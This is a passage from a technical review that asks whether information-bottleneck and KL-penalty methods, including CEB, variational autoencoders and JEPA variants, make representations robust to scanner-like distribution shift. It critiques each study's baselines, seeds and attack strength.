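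In *CEB Improves Model Robustness*, Fischer and Alemi use a simple version. They remove the last layer of an ordinary classifier, add standard normal noise to what comes out, and learn one mean vector μ_y per class. If f(x) is the network's output before the noise, the KL penalty is

½ ‖f(x) − μ_y‖².

These classifiers use noise during training but not at test time. Suppose tumour slides sit at +3 and healthy slides at −3 on a single coordinate. A standard normal prior gives a penalty of 4.5 nats per slide, while a prior with class means at +3 and −3 gives none. If one scanner then moves tumour slides to 3.5 and another moves them to 2.5, the penalty under the class-specific prior is 0.125 nats for each of these slides, the same as the average increase under the standard prior. With class-specific means, a designer can therefore increase the penalty's weight to discourage scanner detail without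 also penalising the separation between classes.

Class means do not eliminate shortcuts, though. If most tumour slides at Hospital A come from one scanner, the tumour mean includes most of that scanner's signature, so the penalty for encoding it is small.

### Results on small photographs

Fischer and Alemi trained 25 of these classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with ρ ranging from −1 to 5, and one deterministic network of the same design. All of them used AutoAugment, which automatically alters the training images. The bottleneck models that trained successfully had about the same clean accuracy as the deterministic network (93.9–95.1%, against 94.4%). Under an attack that limits the overall size of the change to an image, many of them exceeded 80% accuracy, compared with 66% for the deterministic network. Under an attack that limits the change to any single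 pixel, the deterministic network scored 8%, and many bottleneck models beat a network that other researchers had trained to resist that attack.

Fischer and Alemi tested two models on corruptions such as noise and blur, which is the relevant test for deployment shift. The model with weak compression (ρ = 5) had a mean corruption error of 61.2, and the one with strong compression (ρ = 0) had 52.0, which is 15% lower. They did not test the deterministic network on these corruptions, so this is only a comparison between two levels of compression.

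Fischer and Alemi also warn that AutoAugment's default settings alter brightness and contrast, two of the test corruptions. Both models had this advantage, so comparing them still has some value, but their scores can't be compared with those in other papers. For the stronger model, Fischer and Alemi write that training succeeded only with ρ of at least 1 and that the rest fell to chance, yet they report a score for ρ = 0. That score is too low for a collapsed model, because a classifier that gets 90% of images wrong has a corruption error of at least 90, whatever the baseline. They don't explain the discrepancy.

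The same paper also compares 86 models on ImageNet, including plain networks. A later section uses this much larger comparison to separate the effect of the penalty from that of model size.

### The 2021 re-evaluation

Korshunova, Stutz and colleagues (2021), in *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models*, tested both methods again with stronger attacks. Alemi co-wrote this paper and the two earlier ones. The team trained ten models with different random seeds for each setting, along with deterministic networks of the same structure and no other regularisation.

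On handwritten digits, the bottleneck models again showed large gains under the fast gradient sign attack. At ε = 0.5, however, an attacker can turn every pixel the same grey, which limits any classifier to guessing, with 10% accuracy. Some bottleneck models scored well above that, so the attack had evidently missed changes that would have lowered their accuracy further.

They then switched to projected gradient descent, which changes the image in many small harmful steps and keeps the total change within a limit, ε. Each run starts from a random point near the image, so one can repeat the attack and count the image as correctly classified only if every run fails. With 40 steps and ε = 0.2, the bottleneck models' accuracy fell to zero as restarts were added. With ε = 0.1, they were less robust than the plain network after enough restarts.

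Alemi and colleagues found no noticeable difference between sampling the latents and using only their means, but Korshunova and colleagues later found one. A model that will use only the means in deployment should therefore be tested that way.

On CIFAR-10, they used a smaller network and milder augmentation than Fischer and Alemi, so they didn't retest the same models. Under the standard attack with one start, some of their plain networks beat the published score of the specially trained network (45.8%), which was another sign that the attack was too weak. They replaced it with a sequence of three stronger attacks, each with 5 or 10 restarts and 100 or 200 steps. Under these attacks, the plain networks' accuracy fell to zero. The conditional entropy models' accuracy varied widely between seeds, and the best kept 15.8%. All of these models had clean accuracy above 90%. These figures leave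 out the runs that collapsed to chance, which happened mainly at the strongest compression.

Korshunova and colleagues call their results inconclusive on whether a network with a bottleneck is more robust than a plain one. Some of the CIFAR-10 models were clearly better than the baseline, but they could not predict which seeds would produce such models. Imperfect attacks may also account for part of the variation.

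### Two features, and the wrong one still counts

Korshunova and colleagues also built a problem with a known answer, because attacks on real images were hard to interpret. Labels are +1 or −1. The feature x₁ lies between 0 and 10 for one class and between −10 and 0 for the other, so its sign always gives the label. Feature x₂ lies between −1 and 1, and its sign agrees with the label 90% of the time.

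An ideal bottleneck would pass on the sign of x₁, which takes one bit, and ignore x₂. The trained variational bottleneck used both x₁ and x₂. Shifting x₂ by 1, in a direction that depended on the label, made it misclassify some examples because the change in x₂ outweighed x₁.

The setting closely resembles the example by Ahuja and colleagues in which a reliable feature makes an unreliable one redundant. In theory, a bottleneck is most likely to help in this case, but the trained model still didn't do what the ideal one would. Korshunova and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including the optimiser, the approximate objective and the competition between its two terms, but did not establish which was responsible.

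A second problem, taken from earlier work, has one strong feature and 100 weak ones. The strong feature matches the label 95% of the time, and each weak feature is a Gaussian with variance 1 and a mean of 0.3 times the label. Averaging the weak features gives about 99.9% accuracy, but an attacker who shifts each by 0.6 reverses their correlation with the label. Compression should favour the strong feature. The bottleneck classifier was more robust than a linear classifier when it sampled its latents at test time, but not when it used only their means.

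### Why weak attacks overstated robustness

An attack proves that a model is vulnerable if it finds a change to the input that causes a mistake. If it finds none, the model may still be vulnerable, because the search may have missed such a change.

The attacks above search for mistakes by following the slope of the loss. When the loss is almost flat or very uneven around an image, the slope gives little indication of where the nearest mistake lies, a problem called gradient obfuscation. Korshunova and colleagues plotted the loss around several images and found it strikingly flat for a bottleneck model. Latent noise may contribute to this flatness, since an encoder can make the noise harmless by placing images' representations far from the decision boundary, where the loss hardly changes. But the training objective doesn't require the model to classify altered images correctly, so mistakes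 can still lie nearby.

Running an attack only once can overstate a model's robustness. Suppose each run has a 10% chance of finding a mistake near a given image. With one run, the model appears to be 90% accurate under attack. With 50 independent runs, the same model's expected accuracy is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

Corruption tests don't have this weakness, because fog and blur don't depend on the model's gradients, so a flat loss can't prevent the tests from exposing mistakes. The re-evaluation therefore undermines the attack results of 2016 and 2020 but doesn't affect the drop in corruption error from 61.2 to 52.0, though that comparison still has its other faults.

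Accuracy under attack is also a poor guide to accuracy after a change of scanner, so Hospital B has to test scanners directly. In *Enhancing Multiple Reliability Measures via Nuisance-extended Information Bottleneck* (Jeong, Yu and colleagues, 2023), a plain CIFAR-10 network that scored zero under attack still classified 84% of corrupted images correctly. The paper also cites several studies in which training against attacks made networks worse on corruptions. Results can also differ between attacks. Adding batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales activations, raised a deterministic network's accuracy from 66% to 73% under one of Fischer and Alemi's attacks but lowered it from 8% to 0% under the other.

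### Comparing one bottleneck with another

When training uses several noisy samples of the same image, the ordinary bottleneck averages their losses, whereas the variational deficiency bottleneck of Banerjee and Montúfar averages the predicted probabilities and then takes the loss. If two samples assign the correct label probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the ordinary loss is (0.105 + 2.303)/2 = 1.20, while the deficiency loss is −ln 0.5 = 0.69. An occasional bad sample therefore adds little to the deficiency loss as long as the average probability is high. With a single sample, the two objectives are identical.

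Their baseline is the ordinary bottleneck rather than a plain network. Over four runs per setting, their variants had a mean corruption error 6.1–15.5% lower than the baseline on corrupted digits, and between 3.1% lower and 0.5% higher on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. The small CIFAR-10 differences don't mean much, because error on clean images was around 20% with standard deviations of up to 1.8 points between runs, and the corruption scores have no error bars.

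Banerjee and Montúfar achieved some of the gains on digits without changing the objective. In one variant, they kept a single sample but updated the encoder ten times for each update of the head. At the smallest penalty weight, this cut the corruption error by 15.4%, almost exactly as much as using six samples did. A change in the training schedule can evidently matter as much as a new kind of bottleneck, which is another reason to tune the baseline as carefully as the proposed method.

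*Sparsity-Inducing Categorical Prior Improves Robustness of the Information Bottleneck* (Samaddar, Madireddy and colleagues, 2022) lets the model learn how many latent coordinates to use for each image. The paper compares this method with ordinary fixed-size bottlenecks and two other sparse versions, but again not with a plain network. It scores each model by log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct label, which reflects confidence as well as accuracy. The new method scored higher than the others on noisy digits, rotated digits and noisy CIFAR-10 images.

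On noisy ImageNet images, however, another sparse bottleneck did better, which kept more than five times as much information about the input. Samaddar and colleagues suggest that this extra information may explain its advantage. If so, compressing less made the model more stable, contrary to the usual argument. They also found that the size of the latent can make a bottleneck baseline much less accurate. The ordinary bottleneck classified 98.5% of clean digits correctly with 32 coordinates, but an average of only 85.3% with 128, and the results with 128 varied very widely between runs.

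### Keeping every feature that predicts the label

Jeong, Yu and colleagues object that ordinary compression can leave an encoder with only the easiest predictive feature, so the model fails when that feature stops predicting the label. They want z to keep every feature that predicts the label, so that some will still predict it after a shift.

To do this they add a second latent, zₙ, for everything else in the image. Training then combines four parts:

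- The usual bottleneck loss trains z to predict the label and applies the KL penalty.
- A decoder has to rebuild the image from z and zₙ together, so that between them they leave nothing out.
- A small network tries to predict the label from zₙ, and the encoder learns to prevent it.
- Another network checks that z and zₙ together look like independent draws from a standard normal distribution.

If zₙ can't hold label information but the decoder still needs it, that information has to go into z. Forcing it into z is close to the opposite of discarding weak predictors, even though the objective still contains a KL penalty.

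Jeong and colleagues support the design with a lemma. They claim that z alone contains everything the image reveals about the label if four conditions hold: the shift leaves all the label information in the image, z and zₙ together determine the shifted image, zₙ carries no label information, and z and zₙ are independent. As stated, these conditions aren't quite sufficient. If z and zₙ are independent random bits and the label is whether they differ, every condition holds, but z alone reveals nothing about the label. The conditions also apply to shifted images, and training on Hospital A's slides can't guarantee that they hold at Hospital B.

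The experiments are more useful than the lemma because they compare a plain network, an ordinary variational bottleneck and the extended version. All three are small vision Transformers, and the figures are error rates in percent. CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2 are new test sets of 2,000 photographs each, made to resemble the original test set, and CINIC-10 adds downsized ImageNet photographs.

| Test images | Plain network | Ordinary bottleneck | Nuisance-extended bottleneck |
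|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean | 6.08 | 5.98 | 4.97 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 16.0 | 15.2 | 12.3 |
| CIFAR-100, clean | 25.1 | 26.0 | 22.6 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 41.3 | 42.2 | 35.8 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 13.4 | 13.6 | 11.6 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 18.3 | 16.8 | 15.5 |
| CINIC-10 | 23.7 | 23.6 | 22.2 |

The middle column is the closest these studies come to a direct test of the KL penalty under ordinary shift, and it shows almost no consistent benefit. The ordinary bottleneck did better than the plain network in four rows and worse in three. Its biggest gain, on CIFAR-10.2, was 30 more photographs classified correctly. On CIFAR-100, corruption added 16.2 points of error to both models, so the penalty didn't make the network less sensitive to corruption. Three other bottleneck variants had error rates of 15.2%, 15.5% and 17.0% on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, compared with 16.0% for the plain network.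 AugMix, which mixes altered copies of each training image, reached 15.1% without a bottleneck.

The extended version improved every row, and corruption raised its error by less, 7.3 points on CIFAR-10 compared with 9.9 for the plain network. On ImageNet, Jeong and colleagues compared the extended version with plain Transformers of two sizes. Clean error was practically the same, which makes the results under shift easier to interpret. For the smaller model, error fell from 70.3% to 67.1% on artistic renditions and from 80.3% to 77.7% on sketches. Mean corruption error fell only slightly, from 65.9 to 65.2. The larger model showed similar but mostly smaller gains.

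This is decent evidence that the whole method helps under several kinds of shift, but weak evidence that the KL penalty itself does, because the model also has a decoder, two opposing networks and extra losses. The ordinary bottleneck, which has the penalty without these additions, gained little or nothing on CIFAR.

### Pretrained encoders

Today, Hospital B would more likely adapt a pretrained encoder, a case the older experiments mostly don't cover. *Rethinking Layer-Wise Information Allocation for Vision Foundation Model Adaptation* (2026) also notes that most earlier bottleneck research trained the whole network, and it proposes a bottleneck-inspired method for encoders whose weights stay fixed. The method trains a small set of prompts, which are extra vectors that enter a Transformer alongside the image, and regulates the information they affect at each layer. The concern is that prompts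 fitted to one dataset may amplify that dataset's quirks.

Freezing the encoder also limits what a bottleneck can do. If Hospital A adds a bottleneck on top of a frozen encoder, as Alemi and colleagues did in 2016, the encoder's vectors drift as much as before. The added layers can only filter out part of that drift before it reaches the head.

*Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) tests a related approach on CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. The method uses a fixed set of interpretable features to limit how far training can change the pretrained representation. It reached 82.9% on ImageNet and the highest average accuracy among the compared methods on shifted versions of the data, but its lead over WiSE-FT, an established method for robust fine-tuning, was only 0.2 points. This is latent regularisation in the broad sense,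 since it has no KL penalty to a prior. The small lead also shows that a bottleneck for pretrained encoders now has to outperform specialised fine-tuning methods as well as a plain network.

### The experiments side by side

Gains in the table are relative to the baseline named in the same row.

| Study | Shift | Baseline | Gain | Seeds | Main confound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alemi and colleagues | Attacks on digits | Plain network, with and without dropout | Large | 3 per setting | Weak attacks; some robustness remains without the penalty |
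| *CEB Improves Model Robustness* | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | The same bottleneck with weaker compression | Corruption error 52.0 instead of 61.2 | 1 per setting | No plain network; augmentation overlaps with two corruptions |
| Korshunova and colleagues | Attacks on digits | Plain network | None after enough restarts | 10 | Flat loss misleads gradient attacks |
| Korshunova and colleagues | Attacks on CIFAR-10 | Plain network | Up to 15.8 points | 10, minus collapsed runs | Large differences between seeds |
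| Banerjee and Montúfar | Corrupted digits | Ordinary bottleneck | Corruption error 6.1–15.5% lower | 4 | Training schedule and number of samples |
| Banerjee and Montúfar | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Ordinary bottleneck | From 3.1% lower to 0.5% higher | 4 | Differences small beside the variation between runs |
| Samaddar and colleagues | Noise, rotation and attacks | Other bottlenecks | Better in most tests, worse on noisy ImageNet | Several | No plain network; models keep different amounts of information |
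| Jeong and colleagues, ordinary bottleneck | Corrupted CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | Plain network | 0.8 points better and 0.9 points worse | No spread given | Differences may be chance |
| Jeong and colleagues, extended bottleneck | Corruptions, new test sets, renditions and sketches | Plain network | 1.5–5.5 points on CIFAR shifts; 1.9–3.2 on renditions and sketches | No spread given | Decoder and extra losses added along with the penalty |

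## Evidence from autoencoders, predictive encoders and world models

Most encoders with a KL penalty are trained without labels, either to reconstruct an input or to predict a hidden part of it, so the objective doesn't distinguish a tumour from a stain. If the penalty makes such an encoder stable, it probably does so by making it smooth, so that similar images get similar vectors. Autoencoder theory covers smoothness directly, but its experiments use adversarial images and random noise rather than images from new scanners.

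### A robustness margin for autoencoders

*Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the Robustness of Variational Autoencoders* (Camuto, Willetts and colleagues, 2021) defines robustness by how far an image can change before the autoencoder's reconstruction of it changes noticeably. The definition uses probability because the latent is random. A model is r-robust to a change δ if the reconstruction of the changed image is more likely than not to fall within a distance r of the original reconstruction. The margin is the size up to which the model is r-robust to every change.

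Their lower bound on the margin takes four steps:

1. With the image unchanged, sampling noise alone leaves the reconstruction within r with probability p.
2. A change δ in the image moves the latent mean by at most about ‖J‖‖δ‖, where J is the matrix of the encoder's slopes.
3. In the worst case, a flat boundary in latent space separates good reconstructions from bad ones, and the mean moves straight towards it along the coordinate with the least noise, σ_min. The probability of a good reconstruction then falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖J‖‖δ‖/σ_min), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.
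4. This stays above one half as long as the expression in brackets is positive.

The result is

margin ≥ σ_min Φ⁻¹(p) / ‖J‖.

For instance, with p = 0.9, σ_min = 0.1 and ‖J‖ = 0.5, the margin is at least 0.26. If doubling the noise lowers p to 0.8, the guaranteed margin still rises, to 0.34. If doubling it again lowers p to 0.55, the guaranteed margin drops to 0.10, because the noise alone has started to spoil the reconstructions.

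Unlike raw drift, this bound doesn't depend on the scale of the latent space. Halving every latent halves both σ_min and ‖J‖, so the ratio stays the same. But the bound is a first-order approximation and assumes that the change affects the encoder's mean but not its variance. Camuto and colleagues justify this assumption with attacks on several autoencoders, in which shifting the mean caused most of the damage.

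### What a larger β does to the margin

Camuto and colleagues trained β-VAEs on handwritten digits with β up to 10. As β rose, the encoder's noise grew, its slopes shrank and the estimated margin widened. Attacks did less damage, and the decoder still gave the original image a high probability when the encoder was given an attacked version. Too large a β ruins the reconstructions and leaves no useful margin.

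A one-dimensional model shows where the extra margin comes from. Suppose the decoder multiplies z by 3, adds noise of variance 1, and stays fixed as β varies. The best encoder then has variance β/(β + 9) and mean 3x/(β + 9).

| β | Noise σ | Encoder slope | σ divided by slope | Share of a change in x that the reconstruction keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 99% |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 1.05 | 90% |
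| 10 | 0.73 | 0.16 | 4.6 | 47% |

The ratio in the fourth column, which sets the margin, grows more than fourteenfold, but the normalised drift is the same in every row, as in the single-target Gaussian case. The margin improves because each image's latent distribution is wider relative to the distance it moves. If Hospital B switches the noise off and uses the means, it loses that advantage.

The effect on the slopes is also less certain with several latent coordinates than the digits suggest. Camuto and colleagues start from Kumar and Poole's deterministic version of the β-VAE loss, which penalises the squared length of the mean vector. They write that vector as Jx, where J is the encoder's Jacobian at the image x. This is exact for piecewise-linear networks without intercepts. Even for those networks, the penalty applies to the encoder's response along the direction of x, and a change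 of scanner may move the image in another direction.

The margin also doesn't measure reconstruction quality. A collapsed model gets a perfect score on both margin and drift, so Camuto and colleagues' separate check on the probability of the original image is essential.

### Limiting the slopes directly

Barrett, Camuto and colleagues (2022), in *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders*, limit the slopes of both networks during training instead of relying on β to reduce them. Let a be the largest slope of the decoder, b the largest slope of the encoder's mean, and σ a fixed vector of noise levels. The simpler of their two bounds guarantees, for every image, that the reconstruction moves by at most r with probability above ε, provided that the change in the image is smaller than

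√((1 − ε)(r/a)² − 4‖σ‖²) / b.

With r = 4 and ε = 0.5, this gives the following guaranteed margins.

| Largest slope of each network | No noise | ‖σ‖ = 0.5 | ‖σ‖ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11.3 | 11.1 | 10.6 |
| 1 | 2.83 | 2.65 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.50 | No guarantee |

Noise reduces this margin, whereas moderate noise increased the earlier one. The two theorems make different assumptions about the decoder. Camuto and colleagues allow a decoder that changes abruptly at a boundary, so only the noise can smooth it. The other theorem limits the decoder's slope, so the decoder can't change abruptly and sampling only adds variation to its output.

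The experimental results are consistent with this. Barrett and colleagues trained autoencoders on handwritten digits with various fixed noise levels and slope limits, and found that the slope limits affected the estimated margin far more than the noise levels did. The slope-limited models also resisted attacks better than standard variational autoencoders.

The no-noise column applies to a deterministic autoencoder, which has the largest guarantee in each row. Without noise, multiplying the two slopes gives an even larger margin, r/(ab), which is 4 in the middle row. A comparison that attributes smoothness to the KL penalty should therefore include a deterministic autoencoder with regularised slopes, a baseline discussed in the next section.

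### Between and beyond the training images

Cemgil, Ghaisas and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarially Robust Representations with Smooth Encoders*, argue that the standard objective does not constrain the encoder where there are no training images. They demonstrate this with a small model that has a finite set of possible inputs and separate encoder parameters for each. The training loss weights each input by how often it occurs in the data. An input that never occurs has zero weight, so training never changes its parameters, and its latent distribution remains the one set by random initialisation.

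Sampling noise made the decoder in this model smooth, but the encoder was jagged. A real network shares its weights across all inputs, so training on some images affects how it encodes others, but the objective doesn't require it to encode a slightly altered image close to the original in latent space.

Cemgil and colleagues add such a requirement by searching around each training image for the small change that moves its latent distribution furthest, then penalising the distance between the original and changed distributions. They tested this "smooth encoder" on photographs of faces. They then froze the trained encoder, kept only the latent means and fitted a linear classifier for each of 17 attributes, without any protection against attacks. Percentage accuracy for five of the attributes appears below.

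| Attribute | Standard VAE | Standard VAE, attacked | Smooth encoder | Smooth encoder, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bald | 97.8 | 0.0 | 97.4 | 86.5 |
| Eyeglasses | 95.6 | 0.0 | 95.7 | 33.0 |
| Bangs | 90.3 | 0.0 | 89.6 | 27.0 |
| Smiling | 82.7 | 0.0 | 85.7 | 1.1 |
| Lipstick | 79.2 | 0.0 | 80.3 | 0.6 |

New classifiers trained on the standard variational autoencoder's means scored zero under attack on all 17 attributes, even though the autoencoder had trained with the usual KL penalty and sampling noise. This is consistent with the robustness margins, which concern the original decoder's reconstructions. The sampling noise had smoothed that decoder, but the new classifiers trained without the noise.

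The smooth encoder's best results also need some caution because few faces are bald. A classifier that almost always answers "no" therefore scores well, and an attacker may find it hard to change its answer. On smiling and lipstick, where the answers are probably more evenly split, the smooth encoder kept only about 1%. Both encoders are probabilistic, so the comparison doesn't show whether a deterministic autoencoder would have done better or worse.

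Choosing random changes instead of the most damaging ones brought only limited improvement against attacks. Hospital B's shift comes from a scanner rather than an attacker, so changes that imitate its scanner would be a better choice there. Cemgil and colleagues note that their method accepts any pair of inputs that should have similar latents.

### Lower β often generalised better

If the KL penalty makes an autoencoder generalise, a stronger penalty should help it reconstruct unfamiliar images. Bozkurt, Esmaeili and colleagues tested this in *Rate-Regularization and Generalization in VAEs* (2019) by training over 6,000 variational autoencoders. Their main dataset has about 164,000 pictures of a J-shaped block that varies in colour, size, rotation and position. They used 12 values of the penalty weight β, from 0.001 to 5, and trained each setting five times.

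One of their tests resembles a deployment shift. They split the combinations of the five factors in a chessboard pattern, trained on the "black" squares and tested on the "white" ones. The test combinations were therefore new, although each factor value had appeared in training. For example, the training data might include small red blocks and large blue blocks, while large red blocks appeared only in the test data.

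In networks with three hidden layers, lowering β improved the reconstructions in this test and in most of the others. When training images were sparse, some of these networks reproduced a memorised training image instead of the test image. Surprisingly, this happened at high β and was no longer apparent at lower values. On the sparse data, the gap between training and test performance was smallest at β = 0.1.

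When data were sparse, networks with one hidden layer performed best at an intermediate β, which is closer to what textbooks predict. Stopping training earlier removed the benefit of the stronger penalty, so the penalty had apparently been compensating for overtraining. The deeper network also had a clear optimum at an intermediate β on a dataset of three-dimensional shapes, which was another exception.

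Bozkurt and colleagues then separated the KL penalty into a part that limits how much information the latents carry about individual images and a part that pulls the overall distribution of latents towards the prior. With about 16,000 training images, identifying each one takes about 14 bits. Below β = 1, the latents already carried roughly that much, so weakening the penalty further couldn't add information about which training image had been encoded. But reconstruction kept improving as the penalty weakened, and the distribution of latents moved further from the Gaussian prior. Training with only the second part of the penalty gave almost the same results as training with the full penalty.

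Fitting a varied dataset to a single isotropic Gaussian can require sharp bends in the encoder or decoder mapping, which would explain why the penalty made results worse. SIGReg could have the same problem.

Reconstruction error is a harsh test of a penalty meant to discard detail. An encoder could drop the colour of the block, reconstruct it badly and still keep everything a shape classifier needs. These results therefore don't rule out more stable predictions at a higher β, but they are evidence against the general claim that pulling latents towards a standard normal distribution helps an autoencoder handle unfamiliar inputs.

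### Predicting a representation instead of pixels

A joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, avoids reconstructing pixels. Suppose training hides a few patches of a tissue slide. One encoder turns the visible part into a vector s_x, a second turns the hidden part into s_y, and a predictor estimates s_y from s_x and the position of the hidden patches. Training minimises

‖g(s_x, z) − s_y‖²,

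where g is the predictor. Here z isn't the encoder's output, as elsewhere, but an auxiliary input to the predictor. In the standard image version, I-JEPA, it is a fixed marker for the position of the missing patch.

An encoder that gives every slide the same vector makes this loss zero. I-JEPA discourages this collapse by making the second encoder a slowly updated average of the first and preventing the loss from changing it directly. LeJEPA instead uses SIGReg to keep the pooled vectors close to a standard normal distribution. Both versions are deterministic.

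Three variational versions of the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) appeared in 2026. *VJEPA* (Huang, 2026) predicts a distribution over future latents. Var-JEPA (Gögl and Yau, 2026) adds decoders and several KL terms. *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and Stathaki, 2026) introduces S-JEPA. The three models' penalties constrain different vectors, and their main experiments test different things.

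| Model | What the latent penalty constrains | Main comparison | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| VJEPA | The predicted future latents | Recovering a signal under a strong distraction | Deterministic JEPA, variational autoencoder, pixel predictor |
| Var-JEPA | The vectors for the visible and hidden parts, and z | Classification on ordinary test data | Deterministic JEPA and raw features |
| S-JEPA | Only z | New linear heads on several image datasets | I-JEPA |
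| LeJEPA | The pool of encoder outputs | ImageNet accuracy, as Giakoumoglou and colleagues report it | S-JEPA, with much longer training |

None of these comparisons involves training a model at one site and testing it with a frozen head at another. The VJEPA comparison comes closest because it varies the strength of a nuisance factor.

### A distracting signal

Huang simulated a system in which 20 observed numbers mix a four-dimensional signal with a distraction. As the distraction's strength rose from 0 to 8, it gradually masked the signal in the observations. Huang measured how well a linear head could recover the signal from each model's latents, using R² on test data, where 1 is perfect recovery.

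| Model | No distraction | Strength 4 | Strength 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | 1.000 | 0.730 | 0.499 |
| Pixel predictor | 0.999 | 0.756 | 0.578 |
| Deterministic JEPA | 0.930 | 0.999 | 0.930 |
| VJEPA | 0.999 | 0.993 | 0.870 |

The variational autoencoder did worst under distraction despite its KL penalty, because reconstruction favours encoding whatever varies most. Predicting latents helped much more than making them probabilistic. The deterministic JEPA beat VJEPA at both levels of distraction, although its training and test scores at strength 0 are identical to those at strength 8, so one pair may be a copying error. The distraction seems to have been equally strong in training and testing, in which case the experiment measures resistance to distraction already present in training.

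Huang explains the result by saying that a predictive encoder keeps what best predicts the future, however much the rest varies. This is a problem for Hospital B, because the stain on the visible part of a slide is an excellent predictor of the stain on the hidden part. A laboratory stains the whole slide at once, and the scanner's colour balance is also shared across the slide. Training a JEPA on parts of the same slide therefore favours encoding both. To favour discarding them, training would have to predict the vector for tissue under one scanner from the same tissue under another.

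### Better accuracy without a penalty on the encoder

S-JEPA replaces the fixed marker z with a random variable that represents what the hidden patches might contain. During training, one network infers a distribution over z from the visible and hidden patches, while another predicts it from the visible patches alone. A KL penalty pulls the first distribution towards the second, which stops z from just passing the hidden patches' content to the predictor.

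Giakoumoglou and colleagues point out that this penalty does not constrain the encoder's outputs. Their encoder therefore remains deterministic, and they still use the slowly updated second encoder to prevent collapse. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of linear heads fitted on each dataset.

| Task | I-JEPA, smaller | S-JEPA, smaller | I-JEPA, larger | S-JEPA, larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
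| ImageNet | 72.9 | 73.5 | 77.5 | 78.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 69.2 | 70.0 | 83.6 | 85.2 |
| Types of scene | 53.4 | 54.3 | 56.5 | 57.1 |
| Plant and animal species | 43.4 | 43.2 | 48.4 | 44.3 |
| Counting objects | 82.2 | 83.1 | 85.6 | 89.4 |

S-JEPA usually did a little better, but it was 4.1 points worse on species with the larger network. The figures come from single runs, so differences of less than a point may be due to chance. Each dataset also gets its own new head, so the scores don't show whether an existing head would still work after a shift.

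The larger S-JEPA also beat a LeJEPA of the same size on ImageNet, 78.3% to 77.1%. But it trained for 600 passes through the data, compared with LeJEPA's 100, and its encoder processed about 2.4 times as much input in total. LeJEPA, however, used several altered views of each image. Because of these differences, the result can't show whether a KL penalty on z is better than SIGReg on the encoder's outputs.

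The random z does provide an estimate of uncertainty. Drawing it 50 times gives 50 predictions for each patch, and the spread between them correlated with the actual error at 0.33 across all patches. Within a single image the average correlation was only 0.16, so the spread is a poor indicator of which patches in an image have the largest errors.

### Taking the KL terms out

To isolate the effect of the KL terms, Gögl and Yau trained Var-JEPA on simulated observations from two overlapping groups, with different parts of its objective switched off. A linear head then predicted the group from the target vector, where chance accuracy is 50%. Each row averages five runs.

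| Training objective | Accuracy | KL from pooled vectors to a standard normal (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Full objective | 99.3% | 3.5 |
| No KL terms | 98.4% | 20.3 |
| No KL terms, SIGReg added | 98.3% | 2.2 |
| KL terms, no reconstruction | 54.3% | 0.06 |

Removing every KL term lowered accuracy by less than a point but moved the pooled vectors much further from a standard normal distribution. SIGReg restored the Gaussian shape without improving accuracy. In the last row, the vectors are almost perfectly Gaussian but nearly useless. A nearly Gaussian latent space is therefore poor evidence of a good representation, at least for a task this easy. Gögl and Yau tested all these variants on unshifted data, so the experiment doesn't show whether the more Gaussian vectors would have moved less under a shift.

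The shape of the representation can still matter when the head is hard to train. In their experiments on tabular data, which included handwritten digits treated as rows of numbers, a simple neural network fitted to the deterministic model's vectors classified 11.3% of the digits correctly, about what chance would give. With the variational model's vectors it reached 82.2%. But three other kinds of head scored between 81.7% and 85.4% on the deterministic vectors, so those vectors did contain the information needed to classify the digits. The simple network evidently failed to use it, perhaps because of the vectors' scale.

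With those three heads, the variational model scored between 81.0% and 88.5%. Its advantage over the deterministic encoder was much smaller, and in one case it did slightly worse. Anyone who had tested only the simple network would have concluded that the deterministic encoder had lost all information about the digits. Standardising the vectors before fitting each head would have been an easy check.

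### World models and planning

Huang describes recent JEPA-based world models that predict the effects of an agent's actions and plan entirely in latent space. The planner encodes an image of the goal, simulates several sequences of actions and picks the one whose predicted final latent is closest to the goal's. Such planning can turn a small drift into complete failure.

Suppose a robot has to push a block to position 1, and one coordinate of the latent equals the block's position plus 0.3 times the room's relative brightness. The goal picture was taken at a relative brightness of 0, so this coordinate is 1 in the goal latent. If the brightness then rises to 1, the coordinate reaches 1 when the block is at 0.7, and the planner stops there. If the task allows an error of 0.2, the success rate falls from 100% to zero, although the drift is only 0.09 in squared distance.

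Taking a new goal picture under the new lights would fix this example, because the brightness would add 0.3 to both latents. Planning therefore depends on how far the current latent drifts relative to the goal latent, and a test that changes the lighting in both pictures can miss the problem.

### When a stable latent is wrong

Many recurrent world models with random latents first predict the next latent from earlier observations, then correct the prediction with the new camera image. A KL penalty pulls the corrected distribution and the prediction towards each other. This helps filter out camera flicker, but it can also filter out real changes.

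For example, suppose a model learns to track a ball in a shallow bowl. In training, a displaced ball always rolls halfway back to the centre by the next step, so the model predicts half its previous estimate. Its prediction has a variance of 0.1 and the camera reading a variance of 0.9. Weighting each by the inverse of its variance gives

new estimate = 0.9 × prediction + 0.1 × camera reading.

In deployment, the ball lies on a flat table, and someone moves it from 0 to 4. It stays there and the camera readings remain at 4, but the model still predicts that it will roll back. The model's estimates rise from 0.40 to 0.58 and 0.66, then settle at 0.73. The latent has moved by 0.53 in squared distance, whereas a correct one would have moved by 16. A drift score that treated the change in surroundings as harmless would rate the wrong estimate as far more stable.

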